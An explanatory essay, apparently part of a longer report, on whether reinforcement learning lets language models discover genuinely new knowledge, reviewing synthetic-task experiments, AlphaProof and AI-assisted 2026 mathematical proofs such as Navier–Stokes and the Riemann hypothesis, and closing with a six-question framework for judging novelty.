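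In the letter language each macro is a fixed string, so the model might have memorised the useful ones. To test this, Abdulsalam and colleagues used logic circuits and Qwen3-4B, a language model about a hundred times larger. They taught it what each logic gate does, under a meaningless name, and how to eliminate one gate at a time. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers of at most 128 tokens. Before this training, the model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fit the limit but hardly any of the longer ones, even in 1,024 tries. Afterwards, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at the four harder levels in 16 tries, and every one of these solutions used a valid macro.

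| Shortcut | Did training require it? | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X xor (Y xor Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y xor not-Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y xor Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

"Xor" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so Y xor Y is always false and Y xor not-Y is always true. The variables had different names in every problem, so the model could not have relied on memorised strings. The third shortcut works the same way as the first two, by finding a part with a constant value and dropping it. The fourth depends on a different principle, and the model never used it. The model had learned an operation that it could extend to a closely related case, but not a general skill of simplifying logic. This experiment is also somewhat less controlled, since Qwen's original training text almost certainly included Boolean algebra.

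### Learning from failures as well as successes

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, a simpler method that collects a model's correct answers and trains the model to imitate them. Both methods had the same problems and the same reward, which rejection fine-tuning used to decide which answers to keep. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, and reinforcement learning overtook it, by the widest margin on the hardest problems. If reinforcement learning only made the model's existing successes more frequent, rejection fine-tuning should have worked as well.

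Rejection fine-tuning did not fall behind for lack of experiments. The model it produced tried plenty of shortcuts, but most of them were spurious. The explanation that Abdulsalam and colleagues offer is that a correct answer can contain a bad step that happened to do no harm, and imitation copies the whole answer. GRPO, the training method that DeepSeek used, also learns from the failures. If the model writes $G$ answers to a problem and $n$ of them succeed, GRPO makes a given kind of step more or less likely according to the sign of

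$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

where $k^+$ is the number of successes that contain the step and $k^-$ is the number of failures that contain it. Suppose two of four answers succeed, and a spurious jump appears in one success and both failures. The result is 1/2 − 2/2 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the jump less likely. Rejection fine-tuning sees only the two successes, one of which contains the jump, and trains the model to reproduce it.

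The formula leaves out several details of real training, and the researchers show that with unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would push the model in the same direction. The gap arises because real training repeatedly copies a limited batch of answers, including its accidental features.

### What pretraining has to supply

Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the pretraining by changing how much extra weight their text generator gave to contractions. If a string allows three expansions and one contraction, the generator picks the contraction a quarter of the time without extra weight, and four times in seven with the usual weight of 4. Models pretrained on text generated with little or no extra weight never reliably developed shortcuts.

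To test whether those models had just seen too few contractions, the researchers built a text with as many contractions as the weight-2 text but fewer in a row. The model trained on it did about as badly as one trained on text with no extra weight. The difference came from seeing several contractions in a row, which makes sense if a macro is a chain with the middle left out.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied how difficult the reinforcement learning problems should be. They trained models with 100 million weights from scratch on generated word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, such as counting the animals in several zoos. They counted an answer as correct only if every step and the final number were right. Within 128 tries per problem, the pretrained model solved nearly all problems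 with 2 to 10 operations, some with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20.

On problems of the familiar length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever problems the researchers trained on. On the longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. Zhang, Neubig and Yue call this range the edge of competence, where the model usually fails but sometimes succeeds. Easier problems left the model little to learn, and it solved much harder ones too rarely to be rewarded enough. If this is right, Yue and colleagues saw no gain at large $k$ because their base models had already learned most of what the tests required.

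In another experiment, reinforcement learning extended the model's skill to a second setting only when the pretraining text contained enough examples of it. The text included word problems of every length in the first setting, but any problems in the second had only two operations. When the second setting made up none of the text, or 0.1% of it, reinforcement learning on both settings did not transfer the model's skill. When it made up 1%, the model learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations in the second setting too.

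Some theory supports the need for easier problems. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analysed a task in which arrows link points into two chains, and a model must name the last point of the chain it starts on. The reward depends only on that answer. For a simplified one-layer network, they proved that training leads the model to follow the arrows one at a time, and that it can then handle longer chains than it trained on. But the proof requires that enough training problems start near the end of a chain. Without them, the model barely changes even after exponentially long training.

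When a model almost never succeeds at a set of problems, another kind of training can enable it to solve some of them. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that with reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3% on chains of four string functions. A model first trained on examples of combined functions started at about 40%, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to about 50%.

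### The arithmetic of long solutions

A model can gain a new ability even if training only makes it more reliable at steps it already knows. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Chance of getting each step right | All 20 steps right in one try | At least one success in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
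| 80% | 1.2% | 95% |
| 95% | 36% | almost 100% |

If the model gets each step right 50% of the time, it solves the problem about once in a million tries. At 95% per step, it solves it about 36% of the time. Each step has become less than twice as reliable, but the whole solution has become about 376,000 times as likely. In practice, a model can recover from a mistake by noticing it and going back, but the general effect remains.

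Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, call this effect the multiplicative barrier. They tested it on models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, using invented systems of arithmetic. In one system, the model adds three-letter codes letter by letter, with A as 0 and the alphabet restarting after Z, so that ACZ plus BBC gives BDB. Reinforcement learning used only problems with one operation, while the test problems had two to five.

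After training, 22.6% of the test problems that the original models had failed in all 128 tries became solvable, meaning the trained models succeeded at least once in every eight tries on average. Their average success rate on those problems was about 60%. The product of the accuracies on the separate steps predicted success on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

Failing a problem 128 times is weak evidence that a model can't solve it. A model with a 1% chance of success per try would fail all 128 tries 28% of the time, so the original models could probably have solved some of these problems. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some single operations that they had previously handled well.

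Wang and colleagues count the result as a new capability, though one could equally call it sharpening. The training sharpened the steps, which let the model solve problems that had been practically out of reach.

### Knowing the steps without joining them

In other experiments, improving the individual steps was not enough. Yuan, Chen and colleagues invented names for 25 functions that change a string of letters in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). One function doubles every letter, and another removes adjacent repeats. Doubling the letters of abc and then removing repeats gives abc, while the opposite order gives aabbcc. The researchers first taught a Llama model with eight billion weights to apply each function by name. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on pairs of functions, one applied to the result of the other, and tested it on functions kept out of this second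 stage.

Although reinforcement learning used only pairs of functions, the model's accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. A second model, given reinforcement learning only on single functions, reached about 90% on those but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains.

If separate steps were the only obstacle, 90% per step would give about 81% on pairs. The probability of solving a problem must therefore include another factor:

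$$P(\text{solved}) = c \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Here $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the chances of getting each step right, and $c$ is the chance that the model attempts the whole chain. Wang and colleagues' training mainly raised the chances of getting each step right, while practice on pairs raised $c$. Yuan and colleagues used another language model to sort the errors on chains of three functions. Without practice on pairs, more than half of the responses ignored the nesting, for example by dealing with only one function. After practice on pairs, no responses ignored the nesting, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function.

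Reinforcement learning again did better than rejection fine-tuning, which improved accuracy on chains of three by less than 1% when it used the same pairs. On chains of five, the reinforcement-trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one try to about 25 with 1,024. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which the starting model overtook the trained one as the number of tries increased.

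The skill carried over to Countdown, the game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. A model that knew the basics of Countdown solved 17% of its three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on pairs of string functions, and none on Countdown, it solved 35%. A model with the same string training but no grounding in the Countdown basics failed completely.

Abdulsalam and colleagues object that Yuan and colleagues started from a large pretrained model, which may already have been able to combine functions. Llama was certainly trained on a great deal of computer code with nested functions. The first stage of training could also have partly suppressed this ability, since about 116,000 examples with one function each may have taught the model to stop after one. Reinforcement learning would then partly have restored an old ability. Giving the original Llama the function definitions and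 testing whether it can combine two functions would show how much of the ability was there from the start.

Other studies also found that training on skills separately often does not teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models became good at two kinds of mathematical problem through reinforcement learning, but nearly always failed when a problem needed both skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the single skills, but training on single skills does not reliably improve performance on combined tasks. Success also depends on how the parts are combined. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on Countdown could build expressions with structures they had not seen before. The models learned balanced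 expressions such as $(a+b)\times(c-d)$ before deeply nested ones, and remained weak at expressions nested to the right, such as $a-(b\times(c+d))$.

### Choosing between known strategies

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found little sign of invention. They used arithmetic modulo 11, which returns to 0 after 10, with scrambled symbols in place of the numbers. For example, starting from 7, adding 3, adding 10 and multiplying by 4 gives 10, then 9, then 3. Half of the problems gave the starting number and asked for the result, which suits working forwards. The other half gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits undoing the steps from the end.

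The researchers taught copies of a small Qwen model to work forwards, backwards, or either way at random, on problems with two to five steps. Then they trained them with reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps.

| Strategies taught | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

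The model that had been taught both strategies quickly learned which one suited which problem, and got better at carrying them out. The model that had been taught only the forward strategy solved 10.7% of the backward problems before reinforcement training and 11.0% after. Working backwards would have earned it far more reward, but it never learned to do so during that training.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning did not teach a model to link several problems unless it had already studied linked pairs, and they acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The difference may lie in the training problems. Yuan and colleagues rewarded their model for solving pairs, which it could already do sometimes. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained directly on chains of three to five parts, which may have been beyond the edge of competence. Their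 runs were also short, lasting 500 to 1,000 training steps. In the letter language, macros began to spread only after about 5,000 steps, although steps in such different experiments are not directly comparable.

A model that has learned a good strategy may not use it where it matters most. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave a Qwen model the code of a string function and an output, and asked for several inputs that would produce that output. After reinforcement learning, the model solved about 90% of these problems, even for functions it had not trained on. In 85% of its responses, it worked out the inputs logically instead of guessing whole strings one after another.

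On three harder sets of problems, the share of logical solutions fell below 50%, and the model often listed guesses until it ran out of tokens. On the hardest set, where inputs and outputs had different lengths, its accuracy was 6%. The model could carry out the strategy, so lack of skill does not fully explain these failures. The researchers could partly predict from the network's activations which strategy the model would use before it had written any reasoning about the function.

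Pang and Wang largely restored the logical strategy by adding training problems that had exactly one correct input. Lowering the response limit from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000 also made logical solutions more common. A tight length limit also discouraged the slower method in the letter language, because the model could not earn the reward on the harder problems with single steps alone.

### Which kind of novelty this is

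Abdulsalam and colleagues know how the pretraining text was made, and no step in it was a macro, so the macros in the letter language were new to the system. They were not new to humans in any interesting sense, since the researchers wrote the rules and a short program could list every macro that follows from them. The logic shortcuts that Qwen learned were not new to humans either, since they are standard Boolean identities.

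None of these experiments produced a result whose component steps were new. The letter-language experiment could not have, because Abdulsalam and colleagues count a shortcut as valid only if it breaks down into known rules, and class any other as spurious. The correct answers for the function chains and the invented arithmetic also follow from steps the researchers supplied.

Researchers could look for new parts by leaving one rule out of the pretraining and testing whether reward alone teaches it. In the closest existing tests, Zhang, Neubig and Yue's models did not learn a setting absent from their pretraining, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues' forward-only model did not discover how to work backwards. A single missing rule in the letter language would be easier to learn. Given an unfamiliar pair of letters, a model would have only 20 letters to choose from, so it could guess the right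 contraction often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

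## Open mathematical problems solved by language models in 2026

Language models solved several famous open mathematical problems in 2026. A correct proof of an open problem is new to humans unless people have overlooked an earlier one, whereas in the artificial languages the researchers knew every right answer before training began. It is harder to tell whether the ideas in the proofs were new and whether reinforcement learning produced them, because the companies have published little about how they trained the models. AlphaProof, an earlier system from Google DeepMind, is much better documented.

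### AlphaProof

Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The statement to prove is the goal, and each step, called a tactic, either changes the goal or proves it. In a proof that $n(n+1)$ is always even, for example, one tactic could split the goal into two cases, $n$ even and $n$ odd, and further tactics could prove each case.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a program modelled on AlphaZero that treats proving a theorem in Lean as a game. A position is what remains to be proved, a move is a tactic, and AlphaProof wins when Lean accepts the proof. As in AlphaZero, a network guides a tree search, but a tactic can split what remains into several subgoals, and AlphaProof has to prove all of them.

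Training had four parts:

1. The network learned from text and code, then from proofs that people had written in Lean.
2. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements.
3. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and reinforcement learning strengthened the tactics that led to accepted proofs.
4. For the hardest problems, the system generated many variants of the problem and trained on those before it solved the original. The researchers call this test-time reinforcement learning.

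Some of the roughly 80 translations per problem are bound to differ in meaning from the original. This does little harm because Lean checks a proof against the translated statement, so a mistranslated problem is still a valid exercise.

DeepMind tested the system on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for the world's best school students. AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Their combined score was equivalent to a silver medal. However, people first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours in all, according to Google DeepMind's *Breakthrough models AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve advanced reasoning problems in mathematics* (2024).

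The case for crediting reinforcement learning is fairly strong here. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof generated about a thousand proofs for every human one it started with, so nearly all the proofs it learned from were its own. Hubert and colleagues also found that test-time training solved more past competition problems than a longer tree search did. But the training used far more computing power, so the comparison only roughly separates the effect of learning from that of search.

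AlphaProof's solutions were new to the system at most. The people who set Olympiad problems already know the answers.

### Problems that only looked open

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions by searching the literature, and Weil deleted the post.

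Finding a forgotten paper is useful, especially when it describes the problem in different words, but the solutions were new only to Bloom and his readers. The mistake was to treat a list's "open" label as evidence that nobody had solved the problem. The proof checker Lean would not have caught this, because it can verify that a proof is correct but not that it is the first.

Careful announcements now address separately whether a result is correct and whether it is new. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a result about the Riemann zeta function that Claude reached as a by-product of a failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the argument and how it related to earlier work, and another employee worked with Claude on a version in Lean. All three worked for the company making the claim, but anyone can rerun a Lean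 proof.

In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) gave the model optimisation problems that he had chosen because he found no optimal solution reported online. In a few cases, the literature already contained one. The model could search the internet, so it may have found those solutions instead of working them out.

An existing solution to one of the most famous problems is very unlikely to have been overlooked, since thousands of specialists would have noticed it. It is harder to tell how much of the method they already knew.

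### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point, $p$ is its pressure, $\nu$ is its viscosity (internal friction), and $f$ is an outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The second equation means that the fluid doesn't compress. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to whoever settled whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. A solver can prove any one of four statements, labeled A to D. A and B state that a flow without an outside force always stays smooth. C and D state that a flow can break down, and allow a smooth outside force.

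OpenAI proved statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the solution as a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. It was still unknown then whether an unforced flow can blow up.

The idea of using the force came from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most of their colleagues were looking for a blow-up with computer simulations, then proving that the errors were too small to matter. Martínez-Zoroa developed a method without simulations in his doctoral dissertation of 2021. Terence Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains its basic step. Write the equation as $N(u) = f$, and suppose that a slowly varying flow $u_{lo}$ already solves it for some force.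 Now add a much finer ripple $u_{hi}$, chosen so that

$$N(u_{lo} + u_{hi}) - N(u_{lo}) \approx 0$$

The ripple then needs almost no extra force. Repeating the step with ever finer ripples makes the flow more violent each time, and after infinitely many steps the flow blows up.

The hard part is keeping the total force smooth, which requires all its derivatives (its rate of change, the rate of change of that, and so on) to stay finite. If the ripples at step $k$ are $10^k$ times finer than the original flow, each derivative multiplies the size of that step's force by about $10^k$. The table shows the third derivative for two invented rates at which the extra force might shrink.

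| Step $k$ | Third derivative if the extra force is $10^{-3k}$ | Third derivative if it is $10^{-k^2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.0000000001 |

The derivatives in the first column add up to infinity, so that force is rough even though it shrinks a thousandfold at every step. In the second column the sum is finite, as it is for every higher derivative. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, but their force was rough.

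Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but did this research outside his job, began using the method with the help of several language models. Scientific American reports that progress was slow for most of a year, until 15 August, when they obtained a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They published on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI did.

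### What OpenAI's people and agents each did

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. They ran many copies of it as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other.

The researchers gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. They also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force, which surprised the researchers. They then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. They asked groups to try different approaches, used the company's coding tool Codex to collect each group's most useful findings, and passed these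 to other groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents. It finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

The agents supplied the proof, including the Euler result that led to it. People chose the problems, decided when to concentrate on one, and arranged for groups to share ideas. This work didn't require knowing how to prove the theorem, but research directors do much the same, and it can determine whether a project succeeds.

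Buckmaster suspected that his unpublished work with Alpöge had reached OpenAI's model, because almost nobody else was working on the forced version and the two had been putting their drafts into Codex. He asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions, but he accused no one. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) quotes him as writing, "I do not know what their model did, or how." OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the unpublished work. At first the company could not rule out that anonymised data from the two men's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later ruled out any influence, through training or otherwise, from what Buckmaster had typed into Codex over the previous two months.

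OpenAI also says that the researchers assigned all four statements, which would be an innocent reason for the choice of the forced version. But outsiders can't inspect the training data, so they have to rely on the company's account. The rumour may also have helped a little by suggesting that such problems could be solved, much as Kauers and Moosbauer knew that 47 multiplications were possible when they looked for their own method.

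Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published the forced approach, so the agents did not need private drafts to learn about it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* concludes that both teams relied heavily on the pair's work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. On this view, the AI groups contributed the last step, from a rough force to a smooth one.

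That judgement is safer for Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof than for OpenAI's. Buckmaster himself credits the Spanish pair with the basic idea, and Tao calls the new argument a variant of their method that was likely to extend to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI maintains that its proofs differ significantly from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. Quanta's article appeared so soon after the announcement that few people could have studied OpenAI's proof, and specialists would need to compare it with the earlier papers step by step.

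In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that a blow-up can occur with no outside force. Here too the strategy was familiar. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as one of the expected paths, in which one builds an approximate solution by computer and then proves that an exact one lies nearby.

### The Riemann hypothesis

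The Riemann zeta function begins as a simple sum:

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

The sum converges only when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread, which is why many theorems about primes assume that his conjecture is true.

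Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, which stated that he had found the proof "working with Claude". The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis, which concerns a larger family of functions. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Claude's attempts at a readable version came to more than 250,000 pages.

People could therefore check the proof before anyone understood it. They first compiled the code, which makes Lean verify every step. Andrew Sutherland of MIT finished this before noon on the first day, and later repeated it with a variant of Lean in case the proof depended on a bug in the original. Others ran a program called a comparator, which detects whether the code has redefined a symbol so that the theorem becomes trivial. Lean's community certified the proof the next day. People still have to read the final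 statement to confirm that it is the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is short.

Alpöge describes guiding the approach to the proof until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in a remark quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Alpöge is a number theorist, so this guidance may have included the choice of method. An outsider can't divide credit for the proof between Alpöge and Claude more precisely without the record of their conversations.

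Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a vast set of proven and conjectured links between number theory and other fields. People developed these tools over more than half a century. If Tao is right, the proof relies heavily on human knowledge, though it may also contain new ideas. He based this on a very early analysis and expected mathematicians to need some time to digest the proof.

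The first proof's length made it even harder to spot a new idea, which might take two pages to explain, among 17 million lines that are probably mostly routine. Within five days a version of 76,000 lines appeared, less than half a per cent of the original length. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with computer checks, so most of the first proof was evidently unnecessary.

Maksym Radziwill, a number theorist at New York University, complained to Quanta that a proof of this kind leaves the question "why?" unanswered. That is a serious gap if knowledge has to be useful in other situations. The theorem is knowledge that mathematicians can use at once, but the proof's method becomes knowledge for people only when they can apply it to another problem.

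A human may have proved the generalized hypothesis first. On the day of the release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford uploaded a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also aims to prove it. Only a few people had read the manuscript before then, including another specialist, Brian Conrad, who had been studying it for months. Many number theorists are reserving judgement on whether the proof is correct because an earlier attempt by Masullo failed.

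### Minimum spanning trees

The third result is smaller and easier to analyze. Suppose five cables could link four towns at these costs: A–B 1, B–C 2, A–C 3, C–D 4, B–D 5. The cheapest set that connects every town, called a minimum spanning tree, is A–B, B–C and C–D, for a total of 7. It leaves out A–C, the most expensive link in the loop A–B–C, and B–D, the most expensive in the loop B–C–D.

Computer scientists had a method that makes random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of links, $m$. They wanted one that was as fast without randomness. The best they had took longer by a factor that grows so slowly that it never exceeds 4 for any input a computer could hold. The gap made no practical difference, but decades of work had failed to close it. Scott Aaronson (2026) mentions in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his wife, the computer scientist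 Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on the problem.

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved it on 23 November in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). They credited the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, describing them as "entirely generated by AI" and produced "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers chose the problem, checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it. This is the clearest division of labour in the three cases, and the researchers credited the model with ideas they might have claimed as their own.

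However, the result partly relied on older human work. *An Optimal Minimum Spanning Tree Algorithm* (Pettie and Ramachandran, 1999) gave a method whose running time is provably within a constant factor of the number of cost comparisons that any method must make. It finds the best possible strategy for tiny networks by exhaustive search and reduces large networks to tiny ones. Nobody knew how many comparisons were necessary until Khanna, Putterman and Song proved that the number grows only in proportion to $m$. The 1999 algorithm therefore runs in linear time.

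The model's contribution was therefore a way to find the tree with few comparisons. Within days, *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Zadeh, 2026) adapted a central part of the argument, which Zadeh calls the Find and Project certificate, to show that fewer than $5.824m$ comparisons are always enough. The best previous explicit bound was $944m$. Zadeh also proved that some networks need more than $1.641m$ comparisons.

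People understood the idea well enough to improve it, so it was not a lucky trick for one theorem. This is better evidence of transferable knowledge than anything yet available for the Riemann proof. Establishing whether the idea's parts were new would take a search of earlier work on network algorithms.

### Strange codes and old tricks

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The result implies that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity that resembles the determinant of a matrix but is much harder to calculate. Aaronson noticed that both proofs end with diagonalization, which shows that a list is incomplete by building something that differs from every item on it. He calls this "the oldest trick in the book", although the step before it, a kind of compression, is highly nontrivial.

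Aaronson also thought that the two companies' techniques looked similar. Two systems trained on much the same literature might well combine the same known ideas. But the similarity is only weak evidence of such recombination, because the problem may have few solutions.

In October, OpenAI released 372 results at once. One of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, is the best candidate for a proof with new components. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes text messages from Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She writes that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information so that a quick test can detect errors. This one was neither of the two codes that specialists would have expected, and she called it "some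 alien craziness".

Moshkovitz knows the existing codes as well as anyone, so her surprise is much better evidence of novelty than a Go commentator's. But she wrote on the first night, about a paper she found almost unreadable. She described the code as a recursive construction, one that builds larger versions of itself from smaller ones, and its ingredients may turn out to be familiar. She also suspected that a proof with a more natural code exists, in which case the strange code would be new but not needed for the result.

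Tao values such ideas more than the answers, and regards solving a problem as a proxy for gaining mathematical understanding. On 3 September, before either group announced its results, he warned that a mainly AI-generated solution of Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances (Tao, 2026). People often invent new methods because a hard problem forces them to, and they have less reason to try once they have the answer.

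### Why the credit cannot go to reinforcement learning alone

OpenAI attributes its Navier–Stokes proof to a new model and a large number of agents, but has not described how it trained the model. Anthropic has not described how it trained the model behind the Riemann proof either. Both companies use reinforcement learning to train their models to reason, so it very probably contributed to the proofs. It is unclear how much it contributed, because at least three other things could have produced the same results.

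These models were trained on much of the mathematical literature, and OpenAI's agents could look up more of it while they worked. A method that seems new may come from a paper that no reader of the proof remembers, as the Erdős episode showed.

Search is the second. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in solving Navier–Stokes. If one serious attempt takes a million tokens, that is enough for 130,000 attempts. A model with a one in 100,000 chance per attempt would then succeed with a probability of

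$$1-(1-0.00001)^{130{,}000} \approx 73\%$$

A model that training had made a hundred times more reliable would almost certainly succeed. Both models would probably find a proof, so a reader cannot tell from the proof alone which kind of model wrote it. Real agents also share partial results, which makes a large search more effective than this calculation suggests. The dispute over DeepSeek-R1-Zero centered on the same difficulty, with a few hundred tries instead of many thousands.

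Human guidance varied widely. Alpöge steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis for some time, OpenAI's staff moved ideas between groups, and Khanna, Putterman and Song report that they hardly intervened.

An ablation would separate these influences by removing one at a time, as Fawzi and colleagues did with AlphaTensor. One ablation would remove the reinforcement learning and keep the same tools, prompts and number of agents. A model trained by imitation to follow instructions and use tools would be a fairer control than the base model, which might fail only because it is bad at both. Because OpenAI switched its agents to a further trained version of the model partway through, it could also run the earlier version alone and see how far it gets.

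Cost is one obstacle. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that the Navier–Stokes effort used several million dollars' worth of computing. A single repetition would prove little, because the outcome depends partly on chance. The spanning tree problem would be much cheaper to start with, since one model found the main ideas with little help. The experiment would need versions of the model that predate 23 November 2026, because later ones may have been trained on the solution.

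## Telling discovery from recombination across the cases

Asking the same questions about every case makes gaps in the evidence easier to see. The mathematical proofs of 2026 were new to humans, but no published experiment shows how much reinforcement learning contributed to them. AlphaGo Zero did learn by reinforcement learning, but it learned only Go.

### Six questions

1. Is the result correct by a check that doesn't depend on the system? A false result is not knowledge, however original it is.
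2. Is it missing from the training data? If it was there, the system may have copied it.
3. Is it missing from the human record? This takes a wider search, because the record includes a great deal that the system never trained on.
4. How likely would a model trained only to imitate people be to produce it? A very low probability suggests that something besides imitation was at work.
5. What happens when researchers remove an ingredient? If the result still appears without human data, that data did not supply it. If it disappears without reinforcement learning or without search, the missing ingredient helped to produce it.
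6. Can another person or system learn it and use it on new problems? A lucky hit would be no help to them.

In the table, "passed" means the evidence favours discovery by reinforcement learning. The fifth question has two columns because a result discovered this way should still appear when human data is removed, but weaken when reinforcement learning is removed.

| Case | 1. Correct | 2. Not in training data | 3. Not in human record | 4. Unlikely from an imitator | 5a. Appears without human data | 5b. Lost without reinforcement learning | 6. Others can use it |
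|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's move 37 | passed | not tested | not tested | passed | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| AlphaGo Zero's openings | passed | passed | passed | not tested | passed | passed | passed |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | not tested | passed | not tested | not tested | passed | passed | passed |
| AlphaTensor's methods | passed | passed | passed | not tested | passed | passed | passed |
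| DeepSeek-R1-Zero's contest answers | passed | not tested | failed | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Shortcuts in the letter language | passed | passed | failed | passed | passed | passed | not tested |
| AlphaProof's Olympiad proofs | passed | passed | failed | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Navier–Stokes proof | passed | not tested | passed | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
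| Riemann proof | passed | passed | passed | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Spanning tree algorithm | passed | passed | passed | not tested | not tested | not tested | passed |

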